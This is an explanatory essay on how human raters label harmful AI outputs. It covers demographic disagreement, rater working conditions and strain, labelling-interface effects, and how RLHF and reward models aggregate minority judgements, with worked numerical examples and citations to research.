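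Five people trained in safety policy had already judged every picture, and they missed many of the biased ones that DIVE's raters considered harmful, as did two automatic safety filters. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that current evaluations have a blind spot for bias. They may be right, but their choice of pictures guaranteed some of this result, because it left out most of the cases that the trained raters had caught. The original submitter and all five trained raters had called 44% of the pictures in the source collection unsafe, compared with 5.5% of those in DIVE. All five trained raters had called another 37% of DIVE's pictures safe. In DICES, where half of the conversations had previously been labelled "unsafe" and half "safe", the experts were much stricter than the crowd.

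DIVE also includes a test of whether an AI grader can imitate a demographic group. The researchers gave the pictures to a small version of Google's open model Gemma and compared its scores with people's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the pictures identically and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.024 with no demographic information in the prompt. It averaged 0.23 when the prompt told the model to take the perspective of, for example, an Asian woman aged 44 or over. Adding examples of ratings made no real difference.

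The rise from 0.024 to 0.23 may be mostly due to how the prompts explained the scale. The demographic prompts stated that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, while the prompt without demographics asked for a score from 0 to 4 without saying which end was which. Without that explanation, a grader's scores will be close to useless. A fair test would explain the scale in both prompts and check whether the grader's imitation of Black women matched Black women's ratings better than White men's. The experiment gives little reason to revise the earlier finding that models can't predict from a prompt which group will object, though this was a small model and a stronger one might do better.

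### People differ more than groups do

Most of the variation in judgements of harm is between individuals, which the group averages above do not show. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' main results, agreement within groups was never above 0.24, about as low as among people who labelled hate speech by personal feeling. In DIVE, agreement within the broad gender, age and ethnic groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.27, and agreement with people outside the group ranged from 0.23 to 0.25. Knowing that two people are both women, or both White, barely helps a developer predict whether they will agree on a picture.

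Raters in narrower groups sometimes agreed more with each other. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other at 0.33 and with outsiders at 0.24. This was the largest difference in DIVE, and it remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But 0.33 is still far from a shared opinion, so a developer can't assume that one young Black rater's label represents young Black people.

The same is true of the lynching conversation, although Homan and colleagues picked it for its wide gap. In a pool with equal numbers of Black and White raters, race accounts for about 12% of the variation in verdicts. The other 88% is disagreement within each group. Two Black raters chosen at random would agree 58% of the time, two White raters 54%, and one of each 44%. Someone guessing a rater's verdict would be right 53% of the time by always saying "unsafe". Knowing the rater's race would raise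 that to 67%.

A model by Homan and colleagues that used only the identities of the rater and the conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in verdicts. Adding race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raised the figure to 60.4%. The comparison is rough, because 44 raters did not report their race and the two models may not have used exactly the same verdicts. But once a developer knows how strict a rater is, demographic details seem to add very little to predictions of that rater's verdicts.

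Demographic details are more useful for a rater who hasn't labelled anything yet. Those details and the round of data collection alone accounted for 28% of the variation. That probably overstates the effect of demographics, since different rounds used different conversations as well as different people. Even with everything included, roughly 40% of the variation remained unexplained. Some of it is carelessness, and some must be people reacting to particular conversations for reasons unrelated to their demographics.

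Giving raters extra weight because of their group risks the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. If a developer counted every Black rater's verdict on the lynching conversation three times, about three in ten of those votes would still be for "safe". The average would move toward the verdict most Black raters gave, which may be good enough.

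The composition of a pool still matters. A group difference that predicts individual judgements poorly can decide a majority vote, as the 41% threshold shows. It's also easier to predict whether a conversation will divide people than which side a given person will take, which is probably why Shetty and colleagues' network could use race and age to forecast disagreement fairly well. Group membership is therefore useful for recruiting raters and checking whether a dataset leans one way, even though it's a poor basis for guessing what any one rater thinks.

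### How many raters it takes to see a difference

Aroyo and colleagues left the ideal number of raters per conversation for future work, but a standard calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two groups on one output, using the usual 5% threshold:

| True shares saying "unsafe" | Raters needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 36% and 70% | about 30 |
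| 40% and 60% | about 95 |
| 45% and 55% | about 390 |

By this standard, even DICES is slightly too small to reliably detect a gap like the one in its most famous conversation. DIVE had five or six raters from each ethnic group per picture, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' data had at least three from each region per comment. Datasets of that size can reveal a pattern across hundreds of outputs, but they can't show that a group objects to a particular output. Ordinary preference data, with one to five raters per output, can't show either the pattern or the objection unless it records who the raters were and includes many from each group.

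Labelling more conversations doesn't make up for having few raters. Suppose the share of conversations that a rater calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across raters. The average for nine raters then has a margin of error of about 13 points, and having them label another thousand conversations won't reduce it. Homan and colleagues therefore recommend that developers on a tight budget hire more raters and give each one fewer conversations, which also reduces each rater's exposure to upsetting material.

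Doing this for every output would be too expensive. With 30 raters from each of five groups, 10,000 outputs would require 1.5 million verdicts. DICES raters took a median of two minutes per conversation, so the work would take 50,000 hours and cost about $1.8 million at DIVE's rate of pay. A pilot with 350 outputs would cost about $64,000. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a very diverse pool labels an early batch and the developer then recruits mainly from the groups that differed.

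A pilot can find differences only between the groups it recruits and only on the subjects it covers. None of these studies compared disabled raters with others, and only ten of the thousand prompts in DIVE mention ability. A developer who wants to know whether deaf people judge jokes about deafness differently from other people would have to recruit deaf raters and ask them.

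## How working conditions affect the labelling of harmful outputs

A developer could recruit the people it wants and still get labels that misrepresent what they think. A deaf rater who has 30 seconds per joke, or who loses money whenever she disagrees with the client, may not record the judgement she would make with more time and no penalty for disagreeing. This problem affects every view about whose judgements should count, because hurry and exhaustion can distort the labels of a representative public or a panel of disabled people as easily as those of a company's regular raters.

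Most of what outsiders know about conditions comes from jobs that resemble preference rating but differ from it in important ways:

| Job | What the worker does | What the label is for |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Decides whether a post, picture or video breaks a platform's rules | Removing it, and often training software to find similar material |
| Safety labelling | Sorts text or images by type of harm | Training a filter or detector |
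| Preference ranking | Compares or scores a model's outputs | Fine-tuning the model |

The same outsourcing companies may staff both content moderation and preference rating, and a preference rater can see the same violence or abuse as a moderator if it appears in a prompt. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that public sources rarely show how many people move from one job to another. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of fine-tuning that uses a reward model.) Evidence about moderators is therefore only a rough guide to preference raters.

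### What the work exposes people to

Perrigo (2023) reported the best-known case in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm, where about three dozen Kenyan employees labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used these safety labels for a toxicity detector that it later built into ChatGPT, not to rank ChatGPT's replies.

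Workers told Perrigo that they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250 and nearly eight at 70. Some passages were over 1,000 words long, which most people need about four minutes to read. If the higher figure is right, some of the labels came from people who couldn't have read the whole passage.

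All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had read. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, and OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty. Four people are a small sample, although Perrigo also reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

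Siasat's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate* summarises a Guardian investigation, published in February 2026, of Indian women who moderate content. Monsumi Murmu, 26, works from the veranda of her home in Jharkhand and views about 800 videos and images a day, many of them violent or sexual. If she works eight hours, she has about 36 seconds for each. She could hardly sleep for the first few months, and then she stopped reacting. She told the Guardian, "In the end, you don't feel disturbed – you feel blank."

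Another woman, Raina Singh, first flagged scam messages. After six months, her employer moved her without notice to a project where she had to flag child sexual abuse. When she complained about a later assignment to sort pornography, the company answered that her contract was for "data annotation" and that this was data annotation. BehanBox, an Indian news site, also reports that some people apply for "customer service" jobs and learn what the work involves only after signing a contract and finishing training.

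Some of this material comes from outside social media. Rojas's AFP report, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, describes workers who sort thousands of crime-scene photographs so that a model can learn to write autopsy reports. One of them, Ephantus Kanyugi, said he had no mental health support. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, links repeated exposure to such material to anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress. It adds that non-disclosure agreements routinely stop workers from reporting the harm. The report draws on existing research and consultations with people in the field, so it is good evidence that these injuries occur but not of how common they are.

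There is much less evidence about how often preference raters see violent or abusive content. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* describes annotators marking text as "helpful" or "offensive" and having to view such content. But the article combines reports from several news organisations, so it doesn't establish that the same women do both.

Letting people refuse disturbing work protects them, but it also changes who does the labelling. If those who find racist abuse most painful leave the project, the remaining labellers will be those who tolerate it best, and they may rate the abuse as milder than the original group would have. Developers should offer an opt-out and record who uses it.

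### Pay, deadlines and the fear of suspension

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the campaigning organisation TechEquity, is the fullest recent account of American data workers' conditions. The two organisations surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Some respondents rated chatbot replies or tried to provoke chatbots into misbehaving, so the survey is more relevant to preference data than most reporting on moderators. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, and workers with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The survey is therefore evidence that the problems it reports exist among American data workers, but not of how widespread they are.

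Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About two thirds spent at least three more hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for waiting. Pay on international platforms can be much lower. In an earlier study of 250 workers on five platforms, reported by TIME, average earnings were $2.15 an hour, including time spent on unpaid tasks such as looking for work and taking tests.

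Paying raters a fixed amount per task gives them a reason to hurry. A worker at Telus, which supplies raters, described getting five minutes' pay for each video reviewed, though a video could last three hours. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, a rater who spends ten minutes on a task paid as five minutes earns $7 an hour. Researchers often exclude raters who rush, as Aroyo and colleagues did when they built DICES. If deadlines cause the rushing, replacing those raters with others on the same deadlines won't help much.

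Of the 69% of respondents who had a target time for each task, more than half said it was often too short for them to be accurate. More than 60% said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. The tasks they skip are presumably longer and harder than average, so subtle harms may be missing from the data even if raters label everything else correctly. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it changed this policy in late 2024 and told raters to judge the parts they understood.

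Some payment rules could distort harm labels more directly. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, had two hours to make a model misbehave and was paid nothing if the attempt failed. Such terms give workers a reason to report a borderline reply as a success as the deadline approaches. Raters produced some of Anthropic's early harm data by attacking a model, though nothing suggests that Anthropic paid them on these terms.

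Workers also fear losing access to the job. In the survey, 31% said a company had suspended them, and 88% of those went unpaid while suspended. One was locked out for three months until a manager intervened, which the worker took as a sign that an automated system had flagged the account by mistake. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces, Mophat Okinyi describes how the platform Remotasks closed thousands of African workers' accounts in March 2024. Other contributors describe drug dependency among moderators and the effects of paying people in Amazon gift cards.

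Labellers often cannot realistically quit. When Sama ended its work for OpenAI in 2022, most of the Kenyan labellers moved to projects without the $70 monthly bonus they had received for handling explicit content, and others lost their jobs. Some told managers that they had relied on the work to provide for their families. In an interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the Kenyan organiser Joan Kinyua describes people working 18 hours a day without medical cover for their children. She says that a recent law lets them sue the outsourcing firm but not the technology company that uses it.

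Some preference raters are now much better paid. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that brokers such as Mercor and Surge hire lawyers, programmers and journalists to train and evaluate models, sometimes for $150 an hour or more. According to the article, they too are easily replaced. Still, a lawyer on $150 an hour and a moderator in Jharkhand may not work under the same strain. If a developer reports only how many raters it used, outsiders cannot tell which kind of worker judged harm.

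The American survey also bears on the debate about who should rate, because 34% of its respondents reported a disability. Several said they valued being able to work from home, but only three of the 42 disabled respondents had any adjustment made for them at work. Disabled people may already be labelling a good deal of commercial data, yet the studies of how groups differ never compared their judgements with other people's.

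### Reasons to agree with the client

A rater who wants to keep her job needs to know what the company counts as a good label. Only 14% of the American respondents said that the standards for remaining in good standing were completely clear. One worker had to reach 97% accuracy, although the guidelines did not cover many of the kinds of reply that raters had to judge. Another complained that the company treated subjective projects as objective.

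Suppose "accuracy" means the share of 100 test items on which a rater matches the client's answers, and the pass mark is above 96%. A rater who follows every instruction but sincerely disagrees with the client about four jokes will score 96% and fail. Her safest course is to guess what the client thinks rather than judge for herself whether a joke demeans deaf people.

There is some evidence that raters who try to match the client's opinion would hide their disagreements. In DIVE, the gap between Black and White raters shrank when they guessed how harmful others would find the pictures, and a rater trying to match the client is also guessing at someone else's opinion. If many raters do this, their labels will agree more, and the developer may conclude that they see harm in much the same way.

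A developer that uses written rules can fairly reply that raters are supposed to apply its policy and that test items are the only way to find out whether they do, but this defence works only where the policy settles the matter. Perrigo found a case in Sama's documents that the guidelines had left open. A labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if the victim of a rape later seemed to take part willingly, and the documents record no answer. If a hidden test item covered that story, the labeller's score would depend on guessing someone else's view.

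This evidence is worker testimony and reasoning about incentives, so it doesn't show how often raters give in to pressure to match the client. A developer could measure that with a fairly cheap experiment, paying half of its raters a flat rate and the other half a bonus for matching the client. Both halves would label the same outputs, without reference answers. If raters in the bonus group disagreed less with each other, or if the differences between demographic groups were smaller in that group, the incentive would be changing what people recorded.

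### What the layout of a screen can do

Survey researchers have long known that small changes to a question affect the answers. For example, people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such changes also affect how people label harmful text.

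Researchers recruited 917 Americans to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets using one of five randomly assigned screen layouts. Each tweet received labels from three people under each layout.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
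| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Raters were randomly assigned to layouts and saw the same tweets, so the layout probably caused the larger differences. Putting both questions on one screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect this is also the most common layout, because it takes the fewest clicks. Survey respondents often save effort by settling for a good-enough answer, and raters may similarly tick one box and feel they have dealt with the tweet.

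The order of the questions also mattered. Kern and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Beck and others in which raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, compared with 39.3% when it came second. The order of the tweets may also have an effect. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why raters disagree about offensive language, cites a later paper by Beck and colleagues and names item order as a possible influence, but does not include it in its analysis or measure whether each rater labels consistently. Some of what researchers attribute to a rater's background could therefore reflect the items that rater had just seen.

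Kern and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018 often used to classify text, on each of the five sets of labels. For hate speech, the five models' predictions agreed at a Krippendorff's alpha of between 0.75 and 0.84. The majority labels from the five layouts had agreed at only 0.48 to 0.60, but this exaggerates the effect of layout, because different people labelled the tweets under each layout and a new group of three raters would have disagreed to some extent anyway. Training seems to have removed some of the differences, but not all of them.

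The labelling layout had little effect on the models' accuracy. When tested on labels from all five layouts, the hate-speech models scored between 68.1% and 70.4% on a measure that gives equal weight to hateful and non-hateful tweets. They also did no better on labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the others, so they hadn't simply learned one layout's quirks. These results are direct evidence about small safety filters, but they don't show what happens to a chatbot that developers fine-tune on comparisons.

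Kern and colleagues also warn about a newer practice, in which a language model suggests a label and a person checks it. People tend to rely too much on a suggestion that is already on the screen. A rater who loses pay for exceeding a five-minute limit would have even more reason to accept whatever the model suggests.

### Tired and numb raters

Fatigue may also have affected the labels in the same experiment. When raters went through all their tweets twice, they gave fewer positive labels for whichever question came in the second pass. They called 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. The models also predicted offensive-language labels from the second pass less well than those from the first. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired raters may have produced worse labels.

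Fatigue could plausibly explain this, but the raters were also seeing each tweet for the second time, having just judged it on a related question. They may have found a tweet less offensive simply because they had already judged it not hateful. Giving raters new tweets in the second pass would separate the two explanations. Nobody saw more than 100 screens, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people label at the end of a nine-hour shift.

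Interviews suggest that longer spells of labelling affect people. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one crowdworker interviewed about labelling misogynistic tweets said the label might depend on the day's mood, because "non-hate speech" would feel right on a day when everyone seemed too sensitive. Another said that earlier hate-speech tasks were so exhausting that they had to leave the computer every half hour. A developer could check for such effects by slipping the same output into a rater's work on several days and counting how often the verdict changed.

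Numbness would be harder to detect, because a numb rater might be consistent. Murmu described feeling blank, and the sociologist Milagros Miceli told the Guardian that such emotional numbing is a key characteristic of moderation work. But a moderator who no longer reacts to footage of an assault can usually still recognise that it breaks a rule against showing assaults. Numbness is more likely to distort labels when raters judge how harmful something seems, as Anthropic's early raters did. Written rules therefore have an advantage here over surveys of personal feeling.

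The same job could also make people stricter. Singh said that after months of viewing pornography, the thought of sex began to disgust her, and that it still made her nauseous a year after she left. Someone in her position might reject a harmless reply about contraception that she would once have accepted. A team of moderators could therefore include some who have become too lenient and others too strict, and their average rating might barely change.

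A general change in strictness affects safety labels much more than comparisons. A rater who becomes more lenient about everything will mark fewer outputs unsafe. But when she chooses between two replies, she may choose exactly as before, since her leniency benefits both. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the gap between them unchanged.

Her choice does change if she starts to care less about harm compared with other qualities. Suppose that she judges each reply by

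usefulness − w × harm

where w is the importance she gives to harm. Reply A has a usefulness of 3 and a harm of 2, while reply B has a usefulness of 2 and a harm of 0. When w is 1, B wins by 2 to 1. If months of disturbing material reduce w to 0.4, A wins by 2.2 to 2. So an experiment showing that moderators had become more lenient wouldn't tell a developer whether preference data had suffered. It would need to test comparisons in which the more harmful reply is also the more useful one.

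### A shift that more labels would not remove

It is tempting to think that a large dataset will cancel out bad days. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that it won't if strain pushes many raters in the same direction. They use a simple model, in which p is the share of labels that favour one reply under normal conditions, f is the fraction of labels that raters produce under strain, and d is how far strain changes the probability of choosing that reply. The pooled share is then

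(1 − f) × p + f × (p + d) = p + f × d

and the number of labels doesn't appear in it.

Suppose a user writes that she hasn't been able to stop crying since her mother died. One reply offers immediate comfort, while the other quickly suggests a bereavement counsellor. Raters under normal conditions split evenly, but a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, who choose comfort 65% of the time. The pool then chooses comfort 53% of the time, because a fifth of the 15-point difference is 3 points. Another million labels collected under the same conditions would measure the 53% more precisely but wouldn't remove the 3-point shift.

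A reward model that fits an even split gives the two replies equal rewards. To fit 53%, it must put the comforting reply ahead by

ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

A reward advantage of 0.12 for the comforting reply is small, but fine-tuning can amplify its effect. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the ideal fine-tuned model multiplies the odds of that reply by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. A model that gave each reply half the time before fine-tuning would then offer comfort about 77% of the time. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the odds would rise about 400-fold. Both figures are for the ideal model, which real training only approaches.

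The argument depends on strain shifting raters' choices in the same direction. If half of the strained raters become 15 points more likely to choose comfort and the other half 15 points less likely, d averages zero and the pooled share doesn't change.

Raters who share a vendor may also resemble one another in their choices, because they have the same managers, schedules and upsetting material. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if colleagues are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all answer identically. For groups of equal size with one label per rater, the number of raters shrinks in effect by a factor of

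1 + (group size − 1) × correlation

With 1,000 raters in five groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The 1,000 raters give about as much information as 48 independent raters. Near an even split, the margin of error rises from about 3 percentage points to about 14, which is large enough to hide a 3-point shift on a single pair of replies.

Hiring more people at the same five vendors hardly helps. Even 10,000 raters would be equivalent to slightly fewer than 50 independent ones, whereas spreading the original 1,000 across 50 groups of 20 would make them equivalent to about 345. This would improve precision, but the 3-point shift would remain if all 50 groups worked under the same bad conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat the two problems separately because correlation between raters makes a shift harder to detect but no larger.

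The paper presents a hypothesis. Its values for f, d and the correlation are illustrative, and it does not measure the effect of rater strain in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the correlation among these raters and that most evidence of strain comes from moderation and safety labelling.

The general mechanism is still plausible, because raters have shown other shared tendencies in real data. The paper cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in existing preference data tended to favour replies that matched the user's own views. The same arithmetic applies to screen layout, whose effect has been measured. Everyone in a project usually sees the same layout, so f is 1. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, the share of hate-speech labels differed by up to 6.7 points between layouts, more than twice the 3-point shift in the example,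 although the experiment used yes-or-no labels rather than comparisons.

Ordinary quality checks would probably miss a shift of this kind. Developers often test a reward model on preferences held back from training, but if those came from equally strained raters, the model will look accurate. Replacing people with AI graders may not help either, because a grader that has learned the tendency from earlier human labels could pass it on to the next model.

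### How to find out

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will reward replies that acknowledge feelings in the first sentence, offer reassurance without conditions and put off practical advice. Where it is unclear whether a chatbot should refuse or offer support, as when a user hints at suicide, they expect models trained on these labels to keep talking instead of giving a standard refusal. Continuing the conversation could be a serious mistake in some cases and the right response in others.

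Outsiders could run a proposed pilot study on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. Researchers would give three versions the same 200 prompts, on subjects ranging from grief to ordinary factual questions, and measure how the replies differ. The pilot would show whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, but it couldn't show that tired or distressed raters caused that style, since a company might have chosen to make its chatbot warm. Tulu 3 is also poorly suited to studying the effects of human strain, because GPT-4o rated its newly generated comparisons.

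A company with detailed records could test this hypothesis by checking whether a rater's preference for unconditional reassurance grows as her exposure to disturbing material adds up. Such a pattern could have other explanations. Long-serving raters may get different prompts from new ones, and people who can't bear the work leave, so those who remain may have had unusual preferences from the start.

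A randomised experiment would give stronger evidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, and note that this would need ethical review because it could retraumatise people. Both groups would compare the same pairs of replies, and the difference between their choices would directly estimate d. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 65% on one pair, the experiment would need about 170 raters in each group. If d were close to zero across a good range of prompts, the feared shift would be too small to matter, whatever the value of f.

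A developer could test how working conditions affect labels without distressing anyone further by giving some raters relief. It would choose half of its current raters at random, give them paid breaks and a daily limit on disturbing material, and add the same comparisons to everyone's work. It should randomise within each vendor's team, because if it gave relief to some whole teams and not others, it couldn't separate the effect of the relief from other differences between the teams. American data workers would be suitable for such a trial, since only 1% of those in the union's survey had a timed limit on sensitive material and 63% wanted paid time to recover.

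The trial should include yes-or-no harm labels as well as comparisons, because strain could change how many outputs raters call unsafe without changing which of two replies they prefer. It should also run for months, because Murmu's numbness set in only after months of poor sleep, and a few afternoons of lighter work may not reverse it.

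## What pooling does to a minority's judgement

Even if every rater has enough time and records exactly what they think, a minority's judgement can disappear when a developer merges it with everyone else's. In the two jokes about a job interview, joke A mocks the deaf man and joke B mocks the interviewer. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people which joke they prefer. Of the 900 who can hear, 630 (70%) choose joke A. Of the 100 who are deaf, only five do.

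If every person counts once, the pooled result is

share preferring A = 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 63.5%

reward gap = ln(0.635 / 0.365) ≈ +0.55

and the reward model scores joke A higher. If the two groups get equal weight, the result is

share preferring A = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 37.5%

reward gap = ln(0.375 / 0.625) ≈ −0.51

and joke B scores higher, although nobody has changed their mind. The verdict flips once each deaf person's choice counts more than four times. Equal group weights count it nine times.

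If a tenth of the chatbot's users are deaf, this pool is already representative, so better recruitment won't settle which calculation to use. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) makes the general point that even when a developer has a diverse pool, the reward model may not properly account for it.

### From a majority to a near-certainty

Ideal fine-tuning multiplies the odds of joke A by exp(reward gap / β). For a model that began by telling each joke equally often, the results are:

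| Penalty strength β | Chance of joke A if people count equally | Chance of joke A if groups count equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.6% |

If each person counted equally, InstructGPT's β of 0.02 would make the odds in favour of joke A about a trillion to one. A deaf user who asked for a joke would practically always get the one that 95% of deaf raters rejected. Giving the two groups equal weight would protect her, but hearing users would then almost never get the joke that 70% of them prefer.

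The final model also depends on the starting model. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) assume ideal fine-tuning and a reward model that represents the raters perfectly. Even then, with β at 1, the final model matches the raters' split only if the starting model had no preference between the outputs. If it already told joke A 99 times out of 100, the final odds would be 99 times the raters' odds of 1.74, or about 172 to 1. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the starting model gives an output a probability of essentially zero, and no realistic reward can raise it to a meaningful level.

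Xiao and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that when they generated two replies to the same prompt, the starting model usually gave one reply nearly all of their combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a reply's probability is the product of its word probabilities, so a long reply tends to be much less likely than a short one.

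Preference collapse can hurt the majority instead of the minority. The majority's preference would vanish if the starting model almost never told joke A. A weak penalty, by contrast, always favours whichever side has more weight in the pool.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal model would tell joke A 63.5% of the time. Their first version made OPT-1.3B produce near-gibberish, so they restricted the new term to replies that are reasonably likely under the starting model. The restricted version reduced the mismatch between the fine-tuned model and the reward model by 29% on Llama and 41% on OPT. But matching the raters' split is a strange goal for harm, because a deaf user would still get joke A in nearly two out of three requests.

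### A choice shows direction but not strength

Suppose each hearing person gains one point of wellbeing from getting their preferred joke instead of the other, and each deaf person gains L points. Telling everyone joke A instead of joke B changes the total by

(630 − 270) − (95 − 5) × L = 360 − 90L

Joke A is better by 270 points if L is 1, and joke B is better by 540 if L is 10. The break-even point is 4, the same factor as before. The 1,000 choices are identical in every case, so the developer can't learn from them which joke does more good.

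Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. Even if raters always choose the output that is better for them and the developer has unlimited comparisons, no fixed method can rank outputs by their average benefit in every case. A mild preference shared by nearly all deaf raters would produce the same 95–5 split as a strong one, so the split doesn't show how strongly they feel.

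A developer could ask people to score how much an output hurts. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on people's true scores would recover the average benefit. The scores given in practice are less dependable, because people may use the scale differently or exaggerate to get their way. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

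### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an output to each of the others. With more than two outputs, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores. It covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as whether a rater is deaf.

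The Borda count is equivalent to the points method that picked reply C in Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 raters. A developer who trains a standard reward model is therefore using a voting rule, perhaps without realising it.

Whether this rule helps a minority depends on which other outputs the raters see. Suppose the developer adds joke C, which is harmless but dull. Everyone who prefers A ranks the three A, B, C. Everyone who prefers B would rather have the dull joke than A, and so ranks them B, C, A.

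| Joke | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 635 | 635 | 63.5% |
| B | 365 | – | 1,000 | 68.3% |
| C | 365 | 0 | – | 18.3% |

Joke B now gets the highest reward, although 63.5% of people prefer joke A to it. This is because the objectors ranked joke A below even joke C, the dull one, and the Borda count includes those rankings. The objectors would lose this advantage if the developer left out joke C, or if 100 of joke A's fans pretended to prefer joke C to joke B. In the second case, B's wins would fall from 1,365 to 1,265, below A's 1,270. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

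The Borda count still can't distinguish a joke that someone finds slightly worse than the dull one from a joke that ruins her day. It does rank outputs by average benefit if the hidden differences between raters behave like random noise that affects every output in the same way. That assumption is implausible for harm, because deaf people will object mostly to jokes about deafness.

### How much average benefit can pooling lose?

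Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of learning only from comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case value of

best achievable average benefit / average benefit that the method achieves

A distortion of 2 means users might get only half of the benefit available. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and measures each person's benefit from 0 to 1. It assumes each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, so they choose more reliably between two responses when the difference matters more to them.

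Write k for how reliably people choose what is better for them. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is not the penalty strength.) If each person contributes one comparison, then even with unlimited people no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

If people choose the worst possible output over the best in 1% of comparisons, k is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34.

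An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, with invented numbers added, shows where the loss comes from. A chatbot advises school students on applying to college, and one of its many possible replies explains Pell Grants, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. For 19% of students, this reply is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. For the other 81%, this reply is worth nothing and the others are worth 0.1. The first group chooses the Pell Grant reply 99% of the time and the second group 39% of the time, so it wins about half of its comparisons:

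0.19 × 0.99 + 0.81 × 0.39 ≈ 0.50

This reply's average benefit is 0.19, more than twice the 0.08 of any other reply. But every comparison splits about evenly, so the developer can't tell which reply is most beneficial.

Gölz and colleagues show that an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF does worse. If the model can move any distance from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the limit, about 5.5 in this case. If the model has to stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. Under some ways of choosing which outputs to compare, it has no upper bound.

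The exponential result relies on a large mismatch between the outputs that raters compare and those the starting model usually writes. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a newer result by Oko and colleagues that removes the mismatch by assuming both outputs come from the starting model. If the developer also caps extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to k. RLHF therefore probably causes less distortion than the 2025 bounds suggested, at least when developers build it carefully.

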